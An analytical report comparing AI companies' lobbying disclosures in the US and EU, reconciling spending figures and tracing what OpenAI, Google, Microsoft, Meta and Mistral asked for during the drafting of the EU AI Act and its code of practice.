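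POGO's $7.5 million total does not match the companies' own reports. If it was 23% more than in the second quarter, the second-quarter total was about $6.1 million. But for that quarter Anthropic reported $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, a total of $4.42 million. POGO most likely added the fees that outside firms reported. Companies are supposed to include those fees in their own totals, so POGO may have counted them twice. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the dollar totals, as long as POGO used the same method throughout.

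The same problem seems to explain why published totals conflict for OpenAI's earlier lobbying. The table uses figures from the legislative-data site Legis1 and from an unsigned online dossier, Ithildin's *OpenAI*.

| Source | Period | Total | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ithildin | Late 2023 to end of 2025 | $5.01 million | OpenAI's own reports |
| Ithildin | Late 2023 to end of 2025 | $6.95 million | Own reports plus three outside firms' fees |
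| Legis1 | Late 2023 to September 2025 | $5.33 million | Own reports plus two outside firms' fees |

The figures can be reconciled. OpenAI reported $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025, which leaves $4.12 million of the $5.01 million for the period up to September. Legis1 lists about $600,000 in fees for the law firm DLA Piper and $590,000 for Akin Gump. Adding these fees to the $4.12 million gives $5.31 million, within $20,000 of Legis1's total.

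Counting only its own reports, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025. It amended two of these reports, so an article written before an amendment may give a different number. An unsigned dossier's figure for the third quarter of 2025 matches Legis1's, and its figure for the fourth matches OpenAI's filing, so it seems more reliable here than an unsigned source normally would be.

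Anthropic's totals also vary by source. For the third quarter of 2025, Legis1 puts the company's in-house spending at $1.01 million, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million. Fees paid to outside lobbying firms could explain the difference. The safest way to compare companies is to use only their own reports.

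### Counting lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists rather than spending. They searched House disclosure data from 2020 to 2025 for filings that mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists on these issues in 2025 (26% of all federal lobbyists), up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022. About 90% of the 2025 lobbyists were counted because a filing mentioned AI itself.

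This count includes every lobbyist named in at least one report that mentions AI, even if AI was one of ten subjects, as in the Microsoft filing. The 26% is therefore a share of lobbyists, not AI's share of all lobbying. The search also misses some relevant activity because, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, a company lobbying for data centres may write only "energy infrastructure".

Another measure counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because several companies often hire the same person. These pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and 82% of the 2025 total involved corporations or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Google 45 and Nvidia 28. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, is also on the list of the largest clients, with 51, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

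Tanglis and O'Grady's count of lobbyists shows that members of Congress and their staff hear about AI mostly from people paid by businesses. It can't establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. The count includes every company that mentioned AI for any reason, and Congress had also failed to regulate AI before 2023, when far fewer lobbyists mentioned it.

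Dollar estimates for AI as a whole have the same limits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. The figure is a useful sign of growth, but filers do not report what they spend on each issue.

### Whether spending shows direction

The press often treats lobbying budgets as a measure of resistance to regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". According to the same article, companies' stances vary and some favour more oversight.

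Higher lobbying spending is not consistently linked to either opposition to regulation or support for it. Anthropic spent 59% more than OpenAI in the first half of 2026 but has backed more state safety bills. Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter, and its leaders have generally resisted rules on AI development.

A reasonable objection to this comparison is that the bills were in state legislatures, while the money went to federal lobbying. Anthropic could in principle have supported rules in Sacramento while paying lobbyists to block them in Washington, and its federal reports don't rule this out. But if the reports are also compatible with Anthropic supporting such rules in both places, the size of its lobbying budget can't establish which is true.

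Changes in lobbying totals over time are also a poor guide to changes in a company's position. Altman reversed his position on licensing in May 2025. OpenAI's lobbying total rose from $560,000 in the first quarter of that year to $620,000 in the second, but the company was already expanding its Washington office, so an increase of that size would have been ordinary without the reversal.

Lobbying budgets seem to rise with how much a company has at stake with the government, whatever its position on regulation. Anthropic's lobbying grew during its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Its reports for both quarters list defence procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and its acceptable use policy. In June the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS. A company in that position has good reason to hire lobbyists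 even if it wants strict safety laws.

Other companies lobbied on different subjects. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lobbied on export controls, and that Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training. Microsoft's subjects included tax, digital trade and software patents. Meta would probably spend much of its lobbying budget even if it had never trained a language model.

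Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Her claim is more careful than Steinhauser's and is plausible, but the totals in the register can't support it because they don't separate money spent seeking subsidies from money spent fighting audit requirements.

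### Antitrust and the coordinated slowdown

In the third quarter of 2026, companies' public statements could be compared with an unusually specific request to officials. Amodei and Altman were calling for the industry to pace AI development together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so an agreement to slow down might break it. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit claiming that the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, had already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers.

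AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

When the third-quarter lobbying filings came out in October, Gold reported that AI developers had listed antitrust among their lobbying subjects. Anthropic had not listed it in the second quarter. The change fits the timing of Amodei's September essay on pacing.

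Anthropic may still have lobbied on antitrust in the second quarter, even though its *Lobbying Report* for that quarter has no antitrust entry. The report lists the defence bill and, within it, the renewal of the Defense Production Act. That Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out government-sponsored joint plans. It also lets the President make companies prioritise defence orders, which matters to a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could have been interested in either provision, or both.

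On antitrust exemptions, the companies' requests to officials seem to match what their leaders said in public. But an exemption lifts a legal restriction on AI companies rather than imposing a binding rule. Unless Congress attaches conditions, an exempt company may slow down or carry on as before. It might also join its rivals in setting standards that newcomers can't afford to meet, which is presumably what the Trump administration meant by "moat-digging".

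Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, directly accused companies of insincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits. The two requests are compatible, though. A developer who thought slowing down was necessary but pointless for one company to do alone would want a law that binds everyone and, until it passes, permission to make an agreement with competitors.

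The wording of the antitrust exemption would be better evidence of the company's motives than the combination of requests. A narrow exemption that covers only safety limits approved by a public authority, and expires after a few years, would suit a company that wants restraint. A broad exemption would suit either that company or one that wants protection from competition. Law360 describes the request as broad, which lends some support to Ferguson's suspicion. An LD-2 entry on antitrust would not show whether the exemption requested was narrow or broad.

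### The EU Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is a joint database of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and pass them. EU law does not require lobbyists to join it, but a 2021 agreement between the three institutions makes registration a condition of certain kinds of access. An unregistered company cannot, for example, meet a commissioner or speak at a public hearing in the Parliament. The heaviest penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register and the loss of that access.

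Each organisation in the EU register writes its own entry and updates it once a year. The entry lists the EU laws and policies it tries to influence, the number of people who work on this, the associations it belongs to and the consultancies it hires. Companies also estimate their annual lobbying costs, which they report as a band rather than a sum. One band runs from €100,000 to €199,999, so a company could almost double its spending and still report the same band. This matters most for AI developers with small Brussels offices, where one new hire can be a large part of the budget.

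The EU register is also slower. An LD-2 report appears within three weeks of the end of the quarter it covers, whereas a company's EU estimate for January may not appear until well into the following year. Researchers can therefore compare a September speech with lobbying costs much sooner in Washington than in Brussels.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies. The same five spent $18.3 million on US federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios. If that quarter was typical, they spent nearly twice as much in Washington over the year as in Brussels. The comparison is rough because the two registers define lobbying differently. SOMO's total also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic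 and Mistral, and it covers all digital regulation, including competition and online-safety laws that the five companies were already fighting before ChatGPT was released.

Like an LD-2 report, an entry in the EU register lists the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. A company that lobbied to strengthen the AI Act and one that lobbied to weaken it would both list "AI Act".

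The EU publishes records of individual lobbying meetings, which the US federal system does not. Since late 2014, commissioners, their closest advisers and the heads of Commission departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Less senior officials do most of the drafting of laws, and the rule did not cover their meetings while the Commission was writing the AI Act. In January 2025 the Commission extended the rule to all staff in management positions, and it now requires minutes as well. In late 2023 the Parliament extended its own disclosure rule from members with a leading role on a file to all members.

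The published record of a meeting lists its date, participants and subject, so it can show that a company met a particular official a week before a draft changed. It doesn't include the company's position. Minutes may, but an official writes them, usually briefly and knowing that outsiders will read them.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reviewed the register in 2024 and found it useful but limited. Among other problems, it found that the institutions did not publish unscheduled meetings, phone calls or emails, that the public could see only senior officials' meetings, and that checks on the quality of entries were too weak. The 2025 change partly addresses the restriction to senior officials. The other problems matter more for AI, because a company's detailed requests are likely to arrive by email, often as an attachment with suggested wording.

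Lobbying through others is even harder to see. In one of SOMO's cases, a group called the Connected Commerce Council sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament on behalf of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google funded its work in the EU. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

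It is unclear whether paid research counts as lobbying. Amazon and Google both commissioned economic studies that predicted harm from EU digital laws. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote some of them, told SOMO that its work was "evidence-based analysis" rather than lobbying. On that view, the cost of the studies would not belong in a client's lobbying budget, even if the client's lobbyists used them in meetings.

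The largest omission from the EU register is lobbying of national governments. They vote on EU laws in the Council, but a company that lobbies a president or national minister does not have to report the meeting in the register. After ChatGPT came out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to see senior policymakers. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that they met both Commission members and heads of state. Commissioners had to publish such meetings, but whether heads of state had to do so depended on national rules, which vary widely.

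The table compares what each register shows.

| Question | US LD-2 reports | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the company spend? | Quarterly total, to the nearest $10,000 | Annual band, from the company's own estimate |
| On which subjects? | Free text, sometimes with bill numbers | List of EU laws and policies |
| How much on each subject? | No | No |
| Which officials did it meet? | Only the chamber or agency | Named officials, for meetings that the rules cover |
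| Who lobbied? | Names and past government posts | Staff numbers, and names of those with Parliament passes |
| Which side did it take? | Only if the filer volunteers it | No, though minutes may show it |
| What wording did it ask for? | No | No |
| Does it cover chief executives' meetings? | Rarely | Yes, with officials whom the rules cover |
| Does it cover other levels of government? | No, states keep their own registers | No, national rules vary |

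## Released documents on the drafting of the EU AI Act

When the EU register shows that a company lobbied on the AI Act, a released letter can show which words it wanted to change. EU law lets any citizen or resident ask the Commission, the Parliament or the Council for documents they hold, including those sent by companies. The institution has 15 working days to answer such an *access-to-documents request* and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It may withhold passages to protect commercial interests, personal data or decisions that officials are still discussing.

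The OpenAI papers that TIME published on 20 June 2023 came from requests of this kind. To interpret them, readers need to know which version of the Act is in question. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 put the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which it defined mostly by their use, such as screening job applicants. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council adopted its position in December 2022, the Parliament confirmed its own in June 2023, and the two reached a provisional deal in December 2023.

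Perrigo calls the Parliament's June text "final" but also mentions that a round of negotiations was still to come. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary, records that members approved the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent it back to committee for those negotiations. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU adopted the Act in spring 2024 and that it entered into force on 1 August.

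### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the company's first such meeting. According to the Commission's record, they asked officials to clarify the risk framework and worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation". The source added that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

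In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI welcomed the Act, agreed that systems used to make hiring decisions should be classed as high-risk, and made four main requests.

OpenAI's longest comment concerned general-purpose systems. In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, had proposed rules for them. A provider would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused." OpenAI objected that this rewarded providers for not studying misuse, since those that did would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. It suggested exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took "reasonable" measures against it.

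OpenAI also wanted to remove an amendment that would classify some systems that generate human-like content as high-risk. The European Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on a bill, had proposed it in April 2022. In their draft report, they argued that AI-written editorial content and deepfakes of real people could be deceptive. OpenAI feared that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E would become high-risk because they were "theoretically capable" of producing such content. It preferred to rely on the Act's separate disclosure rules, which lawmakers could amend to require measures such as watermarks.

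OpenAI's quotation made this amendment sound broader than it was. The clause on text covered systems "intended to be used" to generate "complex" text, such as news articles and novels, from limited human input, and OpenAI left out all three limits. The other clause covered audio and video resembling real people, so it may not have applied to DALL·E, which made still images.

Third, OpenAI asked for narrower rules on education and employment. The draft's list of high-risk uses of AI included "advertising vacancies" and assessing students. OpenAI thought this might cover a customer who used GPT-3 to help write job descriptions, or test writers who used it to draft questions and then edited them. It proposed wording focused on systems that decide people's access to jobs and education or evaluate their performance.

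Finally, OpenAI wanted to be able to make safety updates quickly. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needed a new *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI asked lawmakers to exempt safety changes that the provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm later seemed likely, the provider would reverse the change and complete an assessment before reintroducing it.

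In the white paper, OpenAI also asked for fast processes for adding new uses to the high-risk list and removing uses that had proved to be low-risk. Perrigo's article leaves out this request, which readers can see only because TIME published the whole paper.

At another meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that "learning by operating", or adjusting models after release, was very important. It also said that instructions could make a model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had found ways around such refusals. He does not quote OpenAI making any request about the Act at this meeting.

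### What happened to the requests

The table compares the four main requests with the Parliament's text and the adopted Act.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Not high-risk by default, but new duties for foundation models | Not high-risk by default, but separate duties for general-purpose models |
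| No high-risk category for human-like content | Category absent | Category absent, but providers must mark AI-generated content |
| Exemptions for low-risk uses in education and employment | Exemption for uses without significant risk, if the provider notifies authorities | Exemption for uses without significant risk, if the provider documents its reasoning and registers |
| No new assessment after safety updates | No specific exemption | No specific exemption, though changes planned at the first assessment do not count |

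Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." This is accurate for the amendment on human-like content, but the other results are less clear.

The Council kept the restriction on misuse in its position of December 2022, despite OpenAI's objection. Negotiators later dropped it when they replaced the whole scheme with two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes these tiers. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but became subject to binding rules that its white paper had not proposed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the late creation of a separate category for *foundation models*, the Parliament's term for powerful models trained on large quantities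 of data.

On education and employment, Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI." The adopted version, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, covers uses on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk of harm, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment, so it probably covers drafting exam questions. But it never applies to systems that profile people. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that education was still on the high-risk list in July 2026.

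### Which requests had a safety case

OpenAI's strongest safety argument was for quick updates, because users remain exposed to a flaw until the company fixes it. Lawmakers did less to meet this request than any of its others. However, the assessments might not have delayed updates for long. Perrigo describes an assessment by EU officials, but the draft let providers carry out their own for most high-risk uses. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that it might not need these assessments, as a provider of general-purpose systems.

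The objection to the misuse clause was also sound, since a law should not penalise a company for studying how people might misuse its product. OpenAI's replacement wording removed that penalty, but it left only a weak duty because the provider would carry out its own checks and decide which measures were reasonable.

The education and employment request was more about proportion than safety. A badly drafted exam question does little damage if a teacher edits it, and OpenAI accepted that systems that make the decisions themselves should stay on the list. The request about human-like content is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. A labelling requirement addresses deception directly, but it does not make the provider test the system or manage its other risks.

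OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Their request explains why the company wrote to officials, but not why it asked for these particular changes.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Most of the other released papers come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which describes itself as a research and campaign group that works to "expose and challenge" corporate influence. Its first report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), uses documents obtained through access requests, data on lobbyists' meetings with members of the Parliament, and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. The second, *Byte by byte* (November 2023), draws heavily on papers the Swedish government released.

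The group was campaigning for stronger rules and an end to secret negotiations when it published this research. These aims affect which documents it looks for and how it describes them, with phrases such as "covert defanging". Its quotations from company papers are more reliable than its descriptions, and it published the Swedish documents in full so that readers could check them.

In a July 2022 paper, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice." That autumn, Microsoft wrote to the Council's Czech presidency, saying the Act needed no specific section on such systems. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk use. Schyns also reports that a Google vice-president, Marian Croak, had argued for this at a public event in April 2022,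 so Google's lobbying matched what it said publicly.

By September 2023 the Parliament had proposed duties for foundation models, and the companies' requests had become more detailed. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side and added a column headed "Meta's suggestion". Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market.

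Some of these requests succeeded and others failed. The adopted Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them but, as Microsoft wanted, does not require them to use independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a public summary of training content, and OpenAI now publishes such summaries. Google and Microsoft also wanted to limit transparency duties to deepfakes or to images, audio and video. The adopted rules also cover chatbots and generated text.

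Microsoft's papers come closest to showing a gap between a company's public statements and its lobbying. In May 2023 its president called for a US agency to license highly capable models. Four months later, the company asked European governments to drop independent experts from the rules for such models. The two positions are compatible, since a licensing agency could rely on its own staff, but the European request would have reduced outside scrutiny.

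On 13 October Microsoft told governments that the Act should focus only on the most capable models, a position much closer to its American proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that Microsoft had inside knowledge, because the press first reported on 17 October that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. That is plausible, but Google had used similar language in early September, so Microsoft could have thought of it without a leak. Later in October, Google asked negotiators to reject the proposed tier. The two companies had taken almost the same line in 2022 but now disagreed about the main idea in the negotiations.

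### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Two smaller European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, opposed binding duties on foundation models in late 2023 and had unusually good access to officials for their size. Mistral started in April 2023 and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Within about two months, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission department in charge of the Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers, which the German group LobbyControl obtained, argued that the Act should regulate applications, not models.

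The French, German and Italian governments then took up this position. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, the three opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Under this proposal, the Act would have covered the ChatGPT app in high-risk uses, but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Meyer, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

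The governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation". A critic in Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that the plan had no external check or sanctions. Without either, the duty to self-regulate would not have been binding.

The December deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models against the three governments' wishes, although it dropped several of the Parliament's proposals. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said the current version was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies, along with the large American ones, "captured" the process. The two companies' satisfaction is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a compromise that both sides could accept.

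Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The companies announced the deal in February 2024, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap is a reason to question Mistral's claim to be defending European independence, but it does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose legal obligations on its main product.

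### Does a match show influence?

When a company's request matches a later version of the Act, the company may have caused the change, or it may have asked for something that lawmakers already wanted or that others were also pressing for.

Several explanations can fit what happened to OpenAI's request to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. Google, Microsoft and several trade associations asked for much the same thing. So did the US government, which told the Czech presidency that risk-management duties for all such providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The Commission had started from a similar view. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that it saw no need at first to define general-purpose AI, "as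 only high-risk use is regulated."

The timing of lobbying meetings can suggest that they influenced the Act, but it can also mislead. In March 2023 the Parliament's rapporteurs proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most in any month of 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had four each. By 26 April the rapporteurs had deleted an entry on general-purpose AI from the high-risk list, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the lobbying worked. But the conservative member Axel Voss had also objected that the March proposal covered many harmless activities, and the rapporteurs needed support from other parties to pass the Act.

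Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators in 2023. ChatGPT may have changed the Act more than OpenAI's white paper did, and in the opposite direction.

Distinctive wording would be stronger evidence, especially if no one else had proposed it. OpenAI drafted a replacement for the misuse exemption, but the adopted Act does not use its wording. The nearest match is in the exemption for low-risk uses. OpenAI wanted the education and employment rules to focus on uses with a "material impact" on people's opportunities, and the Act exempts some systems that do not "materially" influence decisions. This similarity is weak evidence because "material" is such a common word in legal writing.

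After a dinner with Macron that Mistral also attended, Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce something based on it the next. Such testimony is more direct evidence of influence than a match between texts, though a founder may overestimate his effect on a president who already wanted a French AI industry.

Researchers should also count the requests that failed. A company that makes ten requests will probably see a few of them in the final law even if lawmakers ignore its letter, so an article about only those few will overstate its influence. Researchers can also underestimate influence by assuming that a failed request had no effect. France, Germany and Italy failed to remove binding duties altogether, but their demand may have made lighter duties look like a reasonable compromise.

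### What the requests miss

Released documents show directly what a company asked for, which matters more than how much influence it had when comparing its public statements with its lobbying. The main weakness of these documents is their incomplete coverage.

The documents are often released late. TIME published OpenAI's white paper nine months after the company sent it and six days after the Parliament's vote. The copy has a Commission registration date of 11 May 2023, so officials may have filed it only when someone asked for it. The Swedish papers came out faster, and Corporate Europe Observatory published Microsoft's October paper while negotiations were still under way.

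People can request documents only from bodies that the law covers. Individual members of the European Parliament do not have to release information about their meetings in response to such requests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, volunteered that OpenAI had asked her for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's ethics team had preferred voluntary commitments. Access to papers sent to national governments depends on national law. Sweden's release shows what Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to member states, but it does not cover the dinner conversation between Mistral's founders and Macron.

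The companies covered by the released documents also reflect the interests of the people who requested them. Campaigners and journalists asked about large American firms and, later, about the two European developers that had become controversial. If no papers have been released about a company, it may not have lobbied, it may have lobbied by telephone or through an association, or nobody may have asked for its records.

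## Lobbying over the EU code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act covers the duties of general-purpose model providers in only a few articles and leaves most of the detail to the code of practice. Companies that had lobbied over the law could therefore lobby again over what compliance would require. This second round is easier to follow than the first because the drafters published three versions before the final one, and readers can compare each with what companies asked for.

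### Who took part

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, and its new AI Office organised their work. The experts led four working groups and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that about 1,000 participants could give feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 expressed interest and that nearly 400 organisations were approved.

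Model providers had additional access through a series of workshops with the experts who led the groups. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also on the list.

The other 350 or so organisations took part mainly in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling website and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Insiders told the two groups that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but never did. The AI Office held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told participants that only minor changes were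 still possible.

The two groups concluded from this that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels and had an equal chance to contribute. The claim of equal access is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend. Regnier would have had a better defence in the Act itself, which lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise for that reason.

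Companies also complained about access. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but voting on a polling website gives a participant much less influence than spending an afternoon with the people writing the text.

The investigation relies on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Its evidence on access is fairly strong because named participants describe the same restrictions. Its coverage of the companies' side is weaker. The two groups say they asked the Commission and its consultants for comment, but do not mention asking Google, Microsoft or Meta.

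### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The Commission hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while the drafting was under way. Accenture, which sells generative AI services, had bought Intellera in April 2024. The think tank's paying corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

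These ties matter only if the consultants could affect the text. Insiders said the consultants mostly arranged meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A summary could leave out an inconvenient comment, though nobody has produced an example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

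On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera under its own tender rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission had not answered their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

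The complaint's outcome is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries concerning AI, none of them about the consultants. She may have closed the complaint by then, declined to open an inquiry, or counted it as a case about public contracts.

One of the three inquiries concerned the code's content. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, but the code seems to exempt them in some cases. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* sets out her questions about the apparent exemption and the Commission's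 reply. She opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

### What companies asked for

In its confidential paper on the code's second draft, Meta wrote of "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU." Meta took the same position in public. On 4 February 2025, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, called the code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025).

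In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft made Meta's main argument, that the code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". Both companies wanted to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that providers had to address to a list of optional ones. They also opposed a duty to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, saying it would "reverse the burden of proof".

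The two companies made the request about discrimination in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that they coordinated their positions. They are very unlikely to have written the same sentence independently, but they might have copied it from a trade association's draft rather than from each other.

A German law has made more of Google's requests public. It requires companies that lobby the country's parliament or government to describe the rules they want to influence and upload their main papers. Google's entry on the code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers totaling 130 pages. Google sent them to three ministries and to members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economy ministry about a month after the second draft.

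The shortest is a single page for members of the Bundestag, *AI Act Code of Practice*, dated 17 February 2025. In it Google objected to:

- measures that, in its view, had no legal basis in the Act or in EU copyright law
- compulsory risk assessments by outside parties at every step of development
- disclosure of model parameters, computing infrastructure and energy consumption
- detailed information about training data, including licensing agreements

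Google concluded that the code needed fundamental revision. It presented this as a defence of the Act, arguing that the drafters risked losing the Act's balance between innovation and compliance. The argument is respectable, since a voluntary code should not create duties that legislators rejected. But Google had also lobbied against parts of the Act, so it may have appealed to the Act's balance out of convenience.

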